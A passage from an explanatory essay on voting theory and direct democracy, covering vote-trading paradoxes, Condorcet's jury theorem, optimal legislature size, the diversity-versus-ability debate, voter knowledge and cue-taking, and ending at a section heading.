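The farmers then spend too much, because each bargain needs the support of only 51 of them while all 100 pay. Trading can even leave everyone worse off than if nobody had traded. Suppose Lena, Max and Nora each represent one of three districts on a regional council, which is considering six projects, two in each district. Each project costs 600,000 francs, which the districts share equally, and is worth 500,000 to the district that gets it. Without trading, all six would lose by two votes to one. But each pair of members can agree to vote for one project in each other's district. Their two districts then each pay 400,000 francs and get a project worth 500,000, while the third district pays 400,000 and gets nothing.

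| Trade | Lena's district | Max's district | Nora's district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena and Max | +100,000 | +100,000 | −400,000 |
| Max and Nora | −400,000 | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Nora and Lena | +100,000 | −400,000 | +100,000 |
| Total | −200,000 | −200,000 | −200,000 |

Each trade benefits both parties, but together the trades leave every district 200,000 francs worse off. Lena can't protect her district by refusing to trade, because it loses 400,000 if Max and Nora trade without her. All three would vote against a package of all six projects, but a package with one project for Lena and one for Max would pass two to one.

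If each project were worth 800,000 francs instead, the same trades would leave every district 400,000 francs better off. Separate votes would still defeat all six, so they block good projects along with wasteful ones. Vote trading in this council passes any project worth more than two-thirds of its cost. In a large assembly, where a bare majority of districts pays little more than half the bill, it passes any project worth just over half its cost.

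### Repairing the ballot

Switzerland and many American states require each initiative to deal with a single subject. This rule stops sponsors from attaching an unpopular change to a popular one, or from winning a majority by combining small favours to different groups, which is a form of vote trading. But it can also separate questions that voters need to decide together. The hall, the theatre and the rink could well count as three subjects, although voters need to choose which two to build.

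Brams and colleagues would let people vote on packages when two or three propositions are related, either by ranking the packages or by marking all the ones they find acceptable. Either method would almost certainly keep Lena's town from building everything, because everyone ranks that last. But the number of packages doubles with each proposition, so three propositions give eight packages and ten give 1,024. Brams and colleagues think ranking more than eight is probably too demanding. Someone also has to decide which propositions belong together, and that person becomes an agenda setter.

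Voting on one question at a time and announcing each result before the next vote is simpler. In *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, Xia, Lang and Ying give an example in which five people consider a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two people's first choice is the pool alone and their second is the court alone. Another two put the court alone first and the pool alone second. All four would rather have neither than both. The fifth person's first choice is both, and their second is the pool alone. If they vote on the two questions at once, each following their first choice, the pool and the court both pass three to two, which is the worst result for four of them. If they vote on the pool first, it passes, and the court then fails four to one. This leaves the pool alone, which is the Condorcet winner.

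But if the court comes first, they build only the court, unless the fifth voter looks ahead and votes against it. The order can matter as much here as it did in Stearns's slot machine example. Sequential voting gets less reliable with more issues. Xia and colleagues construct a three-issue case in which it produces a package that all but one of the voters rank last or next to last. Looking ahead doesn't always help either. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* shows that strategic voters can end up with a package near the bottom of everybody's ranking.

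Ballots can also link questions directly. Drafters can make a measure take effect only if another passes, which would suit the voter who wants longer sentences only if new prisons are built. When the Swiss parliament puts a counterproposal on the ballot beside an initiative, voters may approve both and then answer a third question about which they prefer if both pass.

In June 1988, California voters approved two conflicting measures on campaign money. Proposition 68 offered public funds to candidates for the state legislature who accepted spending limits, and Proposition 73 banned public funding of campaigns. They passed with about 53% and 58% of the vote, so at least about a tenth of voters must have supported both. Voting for both made sense for anyone who wanted some limits on political donations and didn't know which measure would pass. The state constitution gives priority to whichever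 conflicting measure gets more yes votes, and in 1990 the state's supreme court enforced Proposition 73 and set Proposition 68 aside. But the measure with more yes votes could still have lost a direct vote between the two, and voters had no chance to say which they preferred.

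## When there is a right answer, do many voters find it more often than a few experts?

The town choosing between two sites for its bridge can get the answer wrong, because only one site has firm rock, whereas Californians choosing between two campaign-finance measures could only report what they wanted. Condorcet studied votes like the town's in the same 1785 book where he described majority cycles. His result is the best-known reason to trust many ordinary voters over a few experts.

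### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is right. A voter's competence is the probability that he or she votes for the right one. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions: there are exactly two options, everyone votes for one of them, all voters are equally competent, their competence is above a half, and they are right or wrong independently of one another. For an odd number of voters n with competence p, the probability that the majority is right is

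P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. By Condorcet's theorem, if p is above a half, P(n) rises with each pair of extra voters and approaches 1. If p is below a half, P(n) falls towards zero. Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) call this the theorem's "dark side" in *Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective*.

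As a group grows, the share of its members who are right tends to get closer to p, each member's chance of being right. The typical gap between the two shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size. So a group whose members are right 51% of the time needs about a hundred times as many members as one whose members are right 60% of the time for its majority to be equally reliable.

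| Who votes | Competence of each voter | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 representatives | 60% | 98% |
| 1,001 citizens | 51% | 74% |
| About 10,500 citizens | 51% | 98% |
| 1,001 citizens | 49% | 26% |
| About 10,500 citizens | 49% | 2% |

A small town whose citizens are each only slightly more likely than not to be right does much worse than the 101 representatives, but about 10,500 such citizens match them. If each citizen's competence were only 50.1%, it would take a little over a million to match them. The philosopher Estlund (2012), in *Democracy Counts*, doubts that there is any basis for supposing that average competence is 60% rather than 50.1%. In a large electorate that difference hardly matters, but the difference between 50.1% and 49.9% matters enormously.

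### Shared sources and shared mistakes

The case for many voters depends most on the assumption that they judge independently, which is also its least realistic assumption. A secret ballot doesn't make their judgments independent, because people who never speak to one another still read the same reports.

Suppose everyone in the town relies on a geologist's report about the two sites, and such reports are right 80% of the time. If all the voters follow the report, the majority is right 80% of the time, however many people vote. If instead each voter independently misreads the report one time in ten, a single voter is right 74% of the time (72% from understanding a correct report and 2% from misunderstanding a wrong one). A majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of a very large number is right 80% of the time. Adding voters reduces the effect of misreadings, but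 it can't make the majority right more often than the report.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed this idea into a general model in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a later theorem in which voters are independent given the evidence they share, and that evidence helps them more often than it misleads them. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

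A little copying can reduce a majority's accuracy nearly as much as complete reliance on one source. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews models of copying, including a 1989 model by Philip Boland and colleagues in which voters sometimes copy an opinion leader. Suppose the leader is right 60% of the time, and voters who ignore the leader are right 51% of the time. If 2% of a very large electorate copies the leader, the majority's accuracy falls from near certainty to 60%, because the majority is right only when the leader is. When the leader is wrong, correct votes from the other 98% make up 49.98% of the total, just short of a majority.

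This weakness affects parliaments too, and probably more severely, because members usually vote with their party. Suppose three parties, none with a majority, each follow a leader who is right 60% of the time. The parliament is then right 64.8% of the time, however many members it has, which is less often than the 1,001 independent citizens were. It does better if the parties' members pool their judgements before the leaders decide, but outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens.

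Some dependence between voters is harmless. Marcus Pivato showed that large electorates can remain reliable if the average correlation between voters fades as the electorate grows, as it does when people mostly influence their neighbours. Mistakes in opposite directions even help, because they cancel out. At a cattle fair in 1906, Francis Galton found that the median guess of an ox's weight was within 0.8% of the truth. Everyone there could look at the ox, and presumably they had not all relied on the same tip about its weight.

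Braha and de Aguiar also model the campaign before a referendum. A few leaders never change their minds, and everyone else starts knowing nothing. Repeatedly, a voter picked at random copies another person's view. Suppose three of five leaders favour the right answer. If voters copied only the leaders, each voter would be right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the majority of a large electorate would almost certainly be right. When voters also copy one another, the majority is right only about 69% of the time, because swings in opinion spread through the population. If voters sometimes adopt the opposite of the view they encounter, the accuracy of a very large electorate falls to 50%. Electorates do worse in networks where a few people have very many contacts than in networks where people mostly influence those nearby.

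Voters in this model copy each other without giving reasons, so the model doesn't show the effects of discussion. Discussion also makes votes less independent, because it gives people more sources in common, but it can make each person more likely to be right. According to the encyclopedia, discussion usually improves judgement, although misleading arguments sometimes spread.

### What size of body is most accurate?

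Adding members to a committee helps only if they are competent enough. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time.

A general rule follows from work by Revel, Lin and Halpern (2021), in *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress*. Two newcomers can change the decision only if the existing members are divided by a single vote. The newcomers rescue a wrong decision if both are right, and spoil a right one if both are wrong. If the existing members all have competence p and the newcomers have competence q, the larger body is more accurate when

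(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p).

An expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of nine to one of being right. If two equally accurate newcomers join and the group decides by majority vote, it beats the expert alone only if each newcomer has odds better than three to one, which means being right more than 75% of the time. Less accurate newcomers can also improve the decision if there are enough of them. With more than 30 newcomers who are each right 60% of the time, the group beats the expert alone. But if each newcomer is less accurate than the last, the best group size may be small.

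All this assumes that votes count equally. If votes are independent, the most accurate rule counts everybody's vote and weights it by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The expert would then outweigh five of the 60% voters but not six. A constitution could hardly use this rule, because somebody would have to measure everyone's competence.

In *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018) divide voters into groups of equal size, and each group chooses its most competent member to vote on its behalf. If voters' chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 99%, the average voter is right 49.5% of the time, and a vote of everyone in a large country is almost certain to be wrong. But if households of five each send their best member, those members are right 82.5% of the time on average, and their majority is almost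 certain to be right.

When voters are split into larger groups, the representatives they elect are more competent, but there are fewer of them. In one of Magdon-Ismail and Xia's examples, 2,000 voters have competence levels spread evenly from 44% to 55%.

| Voters per group | Representatives | Average competence of representatives | Chance that their majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone votes) | 2,000 | 49.5% | 32% |
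| 2 | 1,000 | 51.3% | 79% |
| 8 (the best size) | 250 | 53.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 100 | 54.5% | 79% |

Moving from groups of two to groups of eight adds 2.4 points of competence, while moving from eight to twenty adds only 0.7 and leaves 150 fewer representatives. Magdon-Ismail and Xia proved that under mild conditions the best group size stays below a fixed limit however large the country, even though the best member of a huge group is nearly perfect. The most accurate number of representatives therefore grows in proportion to the population. If the number of seats is fixed, as in the US Congress, accuracy falls further short of what it could be as the population grows.

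Revel and colleagues favor the experts even more by assuming that a country can identify its most competent people and appoint as many of them as it likes. Even so, if competence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the most accurate body contains between about 17% (3 − 2√2) and 50% of the population. They suspect that the true figure is about a quarter, which would mean a congress of 2.5 million in a country of 10 million.

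The lower limit is so high because such a population has many competent people. After the best 17% have joined, the next person is still right 83% of the time, which is good enough to improve the body's decisions. Once the best half have joined, each new member is wrong more often than right. If competence runs only from 10% to 90%, the range Revel and colleagues can prove is about 19% to 81%.

Real parliaments are far smaller. Revel and colleagues found that, across 240 legislatures, size grows with roughly the cube root of population, as an older theory based on time spent communicating had predicted. But a parliament can be far from the best size and still be very accurate. The majority vote of the best 145 people in a country of a million is right about 99% of the time if each of them is right 60% of the time, so a larger parliament would add little accuracy.

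Such a body beats a vote of everyone whenever the average voter is right half the time or less. When the average is higher, the small body wins only if the voters' advantage over a coin toss is tiny, and that threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population. In the country of a million, the 145 lose to a vote of everyone if the average voter is right more than about 50.12% of the time. Unless the average voter is very close to a coin toss, whether the body has 145 members or 1,450 matters less than whether the average voter is right 49% or 51% of the time. The models take voters' knowledge as given, so evidence about what voters know is needed to tell whether they are right at least half the time on the questions put to them.

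The models above assume that voting costs the same however many people vote. The answer changes drastically if it doesn't. Magdon-Ismail and Xia also consider costs that rise with the number of representatives, set against a benefit that rises with the population. The best number of representatives then grows no faster than about the logarithm of the population. Each extra representative reduces the chance of error by a roughly constant proportion, so the gain from adding another soon becomes smaller than the cost. Under a logarithmic rule, a country of a billion needs only one and a half times as many representatives as a country of a million. Under those conditions, direct voting on everything would not be worth the cost, even if it were slightly more accurate.

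The most doubtful assumption in both models is that competent people get chosen. A household probably knows which of its members understands taxes, but a district of 100,000 voters may prefer someone for his party or his manner. Representatives also vote on many issues, and Magdon-Ismail and Xia warn that choosing one by competence on a single issue can have disastrous results on the others. They show that choosing by total competence over all issues works if the issues are independent, but to do this voters would need to recognise competence on subjects they don't understand.

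### Should there be many rulers?

Estlund asks why, if citizens may let 500 elected people make their laws, they may not let one person do it. He imagines a "regent", a single elected ruler with a staff and constitutional limits, whom voters can remove. Citizens would have as much say over the laws as they do under a parliament, because in both cases they vote only on who makes the laws.

The political philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends large assemblies as fair, since they give a wide range of citizens' views a hearing. Estlund replies that fairness alone can't explain why a hearing matters, because picking a policy at random from everyone's views would also be fair. People would object to that method because it ignores the reasons for each view. Estlund concludes that the case against the regent must be that larger groups make better decisions. They bring more information about whose interests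 a law affects and more perspectives on a problem, and they have the advantage that Condorcet identified.

But none of these advantages stops at 500 people. If they justify a parliament over a regent, they also favour a referendum over a parliament, unless something outweighs them. Madison answered that elections select wiser people. Estlund objects that if voters can choose a smaller group that decides better than they do, that group can presumably do the same, and so on until only one ruler is left. He calls this the problem of the shrinking assembly and thinks it makes the claim about elections doubtful.

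The models of group size weaken this objection. In the example with 2,000 voters, sending the best person from each group of eight improves the decision, but sending the best from each group of twenty gives a worse result than groups of eight. Some selection can therefore help even when further selection does not. The models give little support to existing parliaments, though, because the most accurate body in them is usually much larger than any parliament.

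Estlund considers another reason to stop at a parliament, which is that full-time work and experience make legislators better at the job. This argument doesn't justify going further, to a single regent, because several hundred people can be full-time legislators. But he suspects that it relies on an "invidious comparison", his term for a claim, which others could reasonably reject, that some citizens are politically wiser. He compares it to giving extra votes to people who can read. Even after correcting for race and class, one could reasonably worry that literate voters share some bias that nobody has noticed.

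The comparison seems too harsh. Saying that someone who has spent three months on a budget knows more about it than they otherwise would is different from saying that educated people are wiser. Estlund admits that his view needs more argument. His point is stronger against rule by experts chosen for their credentials, because a test that selects knowledgeable people may also select people who share interests and therefore make the same mistakes.

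Estlund also notes that some arguments against referendums apply to elections. If millions of people can't discuss a law sensibly, or if money dominates large campaigns, the same may be true when they choose their representatives. Since citizens can't vote on everything, he thinks the practical question is whether to add some referendums to a parliament, though he doesn't recommend a particular mixture of the two.

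### Does diversity beat ability?

A jury votes on two given options, whereas the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups that search for a solution, with each member improving on what the others have found. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example, adapted here to three engineers, Rosa, Stefan and Tilda, who are improving a bridge design. There are four possible designs, and the table shows which one each engineer ends up with from each starting design.

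| Starting design | Rosa | Stefan | Tilda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25 points) | B | A | B |
| B (50 points) | B | C | B |
| C (75 points) | D | C | C |
| D (100 points) | D | D | D |
| Average score | 75 | 69 | 69 |

Hong and Page proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a big pool almost always beats a group of the pool's best individual performers, because the best performers are too much alike. Suppose Rosa is the best engineer on a project, but she gets stuck at design B. Stefan can turn B into C, and Rosa can turn C into D, the best design, so together they reach D from any starting point. Two engineers with Rosa's skills would still get stuck at B.

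The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result in her case for democracy in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a problem will require, and a larger group probably contains more of them, so she expects many people to decide better than a few cleverer ones.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson found a gap in Hong and Page's theorem. If designs B and C are equally good, one engineer may change B to C and another may change it back, and the group may then do no better than its best member. The theorem requires the assumption that no two solutions are equally good, which Hong and Page hadn't stated.

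Romaniega's more basic objection is that the theorem's assumptions almost guarantee its conclusion. The theorem assumes that even the best solver sometimes fails, and that any imperfect solution can be improved by someone in the pool, so a group containing all the necessary people beats the best solver. It also assumes an unlimited supply of identical copies of each solver, so the group of "best performers" consists of copies of one person, who together do no better than that person alone. Hong and Page illustrated their result with a firm that picks 20 people from 1,000 applicants, either the top scorers or a random selection, but Romaniega points out that they proved nothing about that choice. The random group in their proof is large enough to include everyone it needs, usually including the best performer.

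Romaniega then changed the assumptions so that members could disagree and block one another, and proved that a less diverse group beats a more diverse but slightly less able one. Romaniega doesn't claim that this result describes society, only that which group wins depends on the assumptions.

The idea behind the theorem survives in a weaker form. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when a problem has many inferior solutions that any small change would make worse, and when there are many possible ways to search. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research found that diversity matters more than ability for estimating a quantity, while ability usually matters more for difficult technical problems. *The more the merrier?* found that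 large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. This finding is awkward for the theorem because Hong and Page's solvers always recognise an improvement.

Even if Landemore is right about diversity, the argument gives little support to referendums. The benefits in this model come from people taking turns to improve a proposal, which voters can't do when they only answer yes or no. The argument better supports a varied parliament, or the assemblies of randomly chosen citizens that Landemore went on to favour. It also gives some support to popular initiatives, which let people outside parliament propose a design that its members hadn't thought of.

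### Questions without an agreed answer

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the main metaphysical assumption of this approach is that one option is objectively correct. Duncan Black, who revived interest in Condorcet's theorem, rejected the idea that elections have a correct answer. The choice between the two bridge sites does have one. Whether to spend more on hospitals depends partly on facts, such as how many lives the money would save, and partly on how much saving those lives matters compared with other uses of the money.

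Some philosophers believe that such moral questions have right answers too. For the jury theorem, a right answer only has to exist independently of the vote. But people who disagree about the answer will also disagree about who is competent, so nobody can check whether voters or representatives are right more often. The theorem also usually assumes that voters share an aim, but as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes, they may be pursuing their own ends instead of trying to find the correct decision.

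One way round this is to treat the option that serves each voter's interests as the right answer for that voter. If voters are fairly good at recognising their interests, a majority vote among many of them will usually pick the option that is better for most of them. This meets the majority standard but can fail the welfare standard. In the original bridge vote, perfectly competent voters would still have rejected a bridge whose total benefits exceeded its costs.

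Most ballot questions mix facts and values. When the Swiss voted on raising value-added tax to pay for pensions, there was a right answer about how much money the tax would bring in, and experts could estimate it better than most voters. But the vote was also about whether shoppers or workers should pay, and perfectly informed voters could still have disagreed about that.

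## Do voters know enough, and do representatives know more?

The case for trusting many voters over a few representatives depends on the average voter being right more than half the time. The economist Anthony Downs gave a reason to doubt this in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about a question takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to become informed.

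### What one vote is worth

Suppose 2.5 million people vote in a Swiss referendum, and the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. That allows about 250,000 possible results, and one voter's ballot decides the outcome in only one of them, when everyone else's votes tie. If the right decision is worth 1,000 francs to her, her vote is worth 0.4 centimes. Spending an evening reading the official booklet would not be worth her time, even if it guaranteed that she chose correctly. Economists call her choice to stay uninformed rational ignorance.

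A member of the National Council, the 200-seat lower house of the Swiss parliament, faces only about 20 possible results over the same range. The same decision is therefore worth 50 francs to him, and he is also paid to read about it.

The calculation assumes that the voter is selfish. If she cares about everyone, and the right decision is worth 1,000 francs to each of Switzerland's nine million or so residents, her vote is worth 36,000 francs by her own standards. The question is then worth studying even if doing so makes her only slightly more likely to vote correctly. So rational ignorance is a good explanation of why people who vote mainly for their own benefit know little, and a weaker one for people who vote out of duty. The theory also applies to elections, since a voter has just as little selfish reason to study the candidates.

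### Leaving the choice to people who know

People who know little about a question can leave it blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, even though the amendment came first on the ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) explains why someone already in the booth might sensibly skip a question.

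In their example, voters choose between the status quo and a new scheme that may be cheap or expensive. Everyone would want the scheme if it were cheap, and nobody would if it were expensive. At least one voter knows the cost, and the others think there is a 90% chance that it is high. The uninformed voters do best by abstaining, even though they think the scheme is probably expensive, because this lets the informed voters decide. If the uninformed all vote no, one of their votes can change the result only when someone has voted yes, and only voters who know the scheme is cheap vote yes. An uninformed no vote can therefore change the result only by blocking a scheme that everyone would want. If the uninformed all vote yes instead, the scheme passes even when it is expensive.

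Feddersen and Pesendorfer also add partisans, who vote the same way whatever the facts are. If voters behave strategically, a large election in their model almost always picks the winner a fully informed electorate would pick.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested this in 240 small elections. As Houser, Morton and Stratman describe the procedure, the experimenters picked one of two jars at random. Both jars held nine white balls, and one also held three red balls while the other held three yellow. Each participant drew a ball privately, so those who drew a coloured ball knew which jar it was and those who drew a white one learned nothing. The group then voted on which jar it was.

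In theory, when the jars were equally likely and there were no partisans, everyone with a white ball should have abstained. When partisans always voted for the same jar, uninformed participants should sometimes have voted for the other one to cancel out those votes, even if they thought it the less likely jar. Participants did roughly this, though they didn't compensate fully and some did better than others. Turnout, winning margins and the groups' accuracy were close to the predictions.

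In the laboratory, though, people learned from a white ball that they were uninformed. In a real election, a voter with a firm but mistaken belief has no reason to abstain. Evidence from real votes is also hard to interpret. Battaglini and colleagues cite David Lassen's study of Copenhagen, where residents of four of the city's fifteen districts received detailed information before a referendum and were more likely to vote. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people vote when they feel sure of their opinion.

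Voting is sometimes better than abstaining for people who know a little. In *Information and Voting*, McMurray (2009) models voters whose information varies in quality by degrees. The least informed still abstain, but a substantial share of the rest keep voting no matter how many experts there are, because their votes add information of their own.

### Voting by cue

In most elections, the ballot lists each candidate's party, which tells a voter who knows nothing else roughly what to expect. A ballot question usually has no such label. Kang (2003) argues that voters find ballot questions confusing because of this shortage of cues rather than ignorance or heavy campaign spending.

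In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival initiatives about car insurance. The two sides spent more than $81 million, over three-quarters of it for the insurers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. In a poll that the newspaper summarised in *The State* (1988), 81% of respondents said television commercials had made the issues more confusing. Voters passed only Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported.

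In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters about five ballot initiatives, asking what each would do and where the insurance industry stood on it. On all five, voters who knew only the industry's position voted within 2.5 percentage points of those who knew both, while those who knew neither were between 8 and 49 points away.

Lupia's measure of knowledge gave people credit for leaving the wrong boxes blank, so someone who guessed once per question had about an even chance of counting as well informed. The table uses a stricter score for the same survey, adding a point for each correct tick and subtracting one for each wrong tick. The figures are distances, in percentage points, from the vote of those who knew both the contents and the industry's position.

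| What voters knew | Prop. 100 | Prop. 101 | Prop. 103 | Prop. 104 | Prop. 106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the industry's position | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Only the contents | 22 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Neither | 31 | 11 | 36 | 18 | 35 |

The cue still works, though less perfectly. On every initiative, people who knew only the insurers' position voted more like the best-informed group than people who knew only the initiative's contents did. This doesn't prove that the best-informed group voted in its own interest. Lupia also studied an unusually easy cue, since nearly everyone knows what an insurance company wants from a law on insurance. In later work with the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, he argued that an endorsement can replace knowledge only if the voter thinks the endorser understands the subject and either shares the voter's interests or has another reason to be honest,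 such as a penalty for lying.

Later tests have been less encouraging. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling stations in San Diego in November 2008. One measure on the ballot, Proposition 7, would have made utilities generate half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The interviewers asked voters whether they favoured much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills and, several minutes later, how they had voted. They also asked about two facts and the utilities' position. Only 2.4% got all three right. Voters who knew the utilities' position matched their vote to their stated preference as often as voters who knew the facts, as Lupia would expect, but voters who knew neither did so just as often.

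About 26% of the San Diego sample voted against the preference they had stated. These mismatches didn't cancel out, because 35.7% of those who favoured renewable energy voted no, while only 12.5% of those who opposed it voted yes. At those rates, a policy that 60% of voters favoured would get 44% of the vote, and a policy would need about 72% support to pass. Burnett and colleagues think many people vote no defensively when a measure is complicated. But some supporters of renewable energy may have had good reasons to dislike this particular measure, in which case their votes weren't mistakes.

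Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, tested endorsements on three measures: a North Carolina amendment on marriage that President Obama opposed, and California proposals on term limits and tobacco tax. An endorsement had a significant effect in 7 of 15 tests, where it could change the probability of a yes vote by as much as 50%. Burnett and McCubbins suggest printing trustworthy endorsements on the ballot, which would help but would also give power to whoever decides which ones are trustworthy.

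### When the cue comes from a politician

Swiss voters can follow the representatives who have already voted on the same text in parliament. Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, measured how much these representatives influence voters. Simply comparing cantons wouldn't isolate that influence, because cantons that elect supporters of a proposal probably contain more voters who like it. A high yes share there could come from the voters' own opinions.

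Kläy and colleagues therefore studied close elections. In each canton, they identified the candidate who narrowly won a seat in the National Council and the one who narrowly missed, then looked only at later popular votes on which the two took opposite sides. Voters in a canton where a proposal's supporter narrowly won should be much like voters in a canton where the supporter narrowly lost, so if their yes shares differ, the likely cause is who got the seat. This method is called a regression discontinuity design because it looks for a jump in the outcome at the threshold between losing and winning.

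The data cover 263 federal votes between 1996 and 2026 in 26 cantons, or 6,838 cantonal results. In 1,366 of these, the two candidates disagreed on the proposal. The main estimate uses the 748 in which the proposal's supporter had won or lost the election by at most 3.7% of the votes cast. Having a supporter in parliament instead of an opponent raised the canton's yes share by 8.7 percentage points, from an average of about 47% to 56%. Turnout didn't change, so the representatives seem to have changed people's votes rather than brought more of their own side to the polls.

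Several checks support the result. The jump appears at the line between losing and winning but not at other points Kläy and colleagues tried. It also appears in surveys of how individuals said they voted. The size of the jump is less certain. It is about 21 points with only the very closest races and 5.6 points with a range of margins twice as wide as in the main estimate.

There are also reasons for caution about the data. Candidates who never entered parliament have no voting record, so Kläy and colleagues assumed they agreed with their party. This is mostly safe, since elected members voted against their party's recommendation only 6% of the time. The same two candidates also stay in the comparison for a whole four-year term, so the 1,366 cases come from at most 208 cantonal elections. And 8.7 points is a large effect for one seat in Zurich, which has 36. The main estimate gives more weight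 to small cantons, where one member is more prominent, but Kläy and colleagues report similar results without the weighting.

They also found that representatives' influence was large on proposals that voters found hard to understand and close to zero on easy ones. It also seemed larger on proposals with little media coverage, but that difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that people follow politicians when they lack other information. Kläy and colleagues also expected more influence on votes that people considered unimportant, since few would bother to learn about them, but found more on the important ones. This fits the explanation less well, though they count it as support. Perhaps people look for guidance only when they care about the result.

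The design can't show whether voters were persuaded by arguments, learned facts or trusted their party. The result also applies only to cantons with close races between candidates who disagreed. The study doesn't imply that parliament can shift the vote by 8.7 points nationwide, since supporters and opponents both have seats and their influence partly cancels out. A shift that large would have reversed two of the four Swiss results of November 2026, on the pension tax and arms exports.

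Even so, a referendum is a less independent check on parliament than it seems. If voters copy their representatives on complicated questions, they will tend to repeat parliament's mistakes, just as voters in the jury models repeated the mistakes of the opinion leader they copied. Whether that makes decisions worse depends on how good the representatives' judgement is. Kläy and colleagues leave this open, but they expect the influence to help if representatives know more and have to answer to voters, and to do harm if representatives' interests differ from the public's.

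### Mistakes that don't cancel out

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that the main problem is that voters make the same mistakes as each other, not that they are ignorant. If voters were merely ignorant, their errors would be random and cancel out, and the informed minority would decide the result. He used a 1996 survey that put the same questions about the economy to about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists. Compared with the economists, the public underestimated the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners, worried too much about saving jobs, and was too pessimistic. For example, much of the public blamed foreign aid for the economy's problems, but hardly any of the economists did.

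Economists are richer than average and have safer jobs, which could explain their opinions. Caplan therefore estimated what people would believe if they had an economics doctorate but kept their own income, job security and politics. Most of the gap between economists and the public remained. Extending Downs's argument, he says people indulge false beliefs that flatter or comfort them because their own vote won't decide anything, so voting on those beliefs does them no harm. He accepts that most voters want what is good for the country, but thinks this makes them more united behind bad policies.

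This evidence is strong where the economists are right, as they surely were about foreign aid, which is a tiny share of US spending. It is weaker where experts may share a bias. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that imports from China had eliminated many jobs in some American regions and that these regions adjusted slowly, so the public's worries about trade were more reasonable than they looked in 1996.

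Caplan's argument also applies to elections, since politicians who need votes will promise what misinformed voters want. He still sees a small advantage for representatives. Because voters also punish bad results, representatives can sometimes ignore those wishes and choose policies that work. This supports having representatives act as trustees, but only to the extent that voters can notice results.

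In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that most people vote out of loyalty to a party or social group and then adopt its opinions, and that voters punish governments for things no government controls. Their best-known example is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, after which President Woodrow Wilson did worse in the beach counties that autumn. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall (2018) checked other fatal shark attacks in American history and found little sign that they affected presidential elections, so the example is probably weaker evidence than it seemed. The argument about loyalty doesn't depend on this example and has much better support.

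Achen and Bartels also criticize referendums. They point to American towns that voted against adding fluoride, which protects teeth, to their drinking water after campaigns that exaggerated its dangers. But their evidence counts more against elections than against referendums, in which voters at least decide on the policy itself. If voters can't tell good governments from unlucky ones, the threat of removal, which is all Riker wanted from democracy, gives officials little reason to govern well.

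In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens can fairly object to laws that result from ignorant or irrational votes, just as a defendant could object to the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence. He proposes experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version would require people to pass a test before voting, and another would give extra votes to those who pass. A third would let everyone vote and take a short test, then use statistics to estimate what the same public would have chosen if it had been fully informed.

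Estlund's objection to rule by the educated applies here, because people who pass a test may share a bias that the test doesn't detect. Brennan replies that most people don't vote selfishly, so a group with fewer votes won't necessarily lose out. But a group can also lose out because other voters don't know about its problems. The statistical version reduces this danger by including everyone's circumstances in the calculation. Someone would still have to write the test, and governments have abused that power. Southern US states used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting. Brennan's argument isn't a defence of parliaments either, since the voters he considers incompetent elect them.

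### What representatives know

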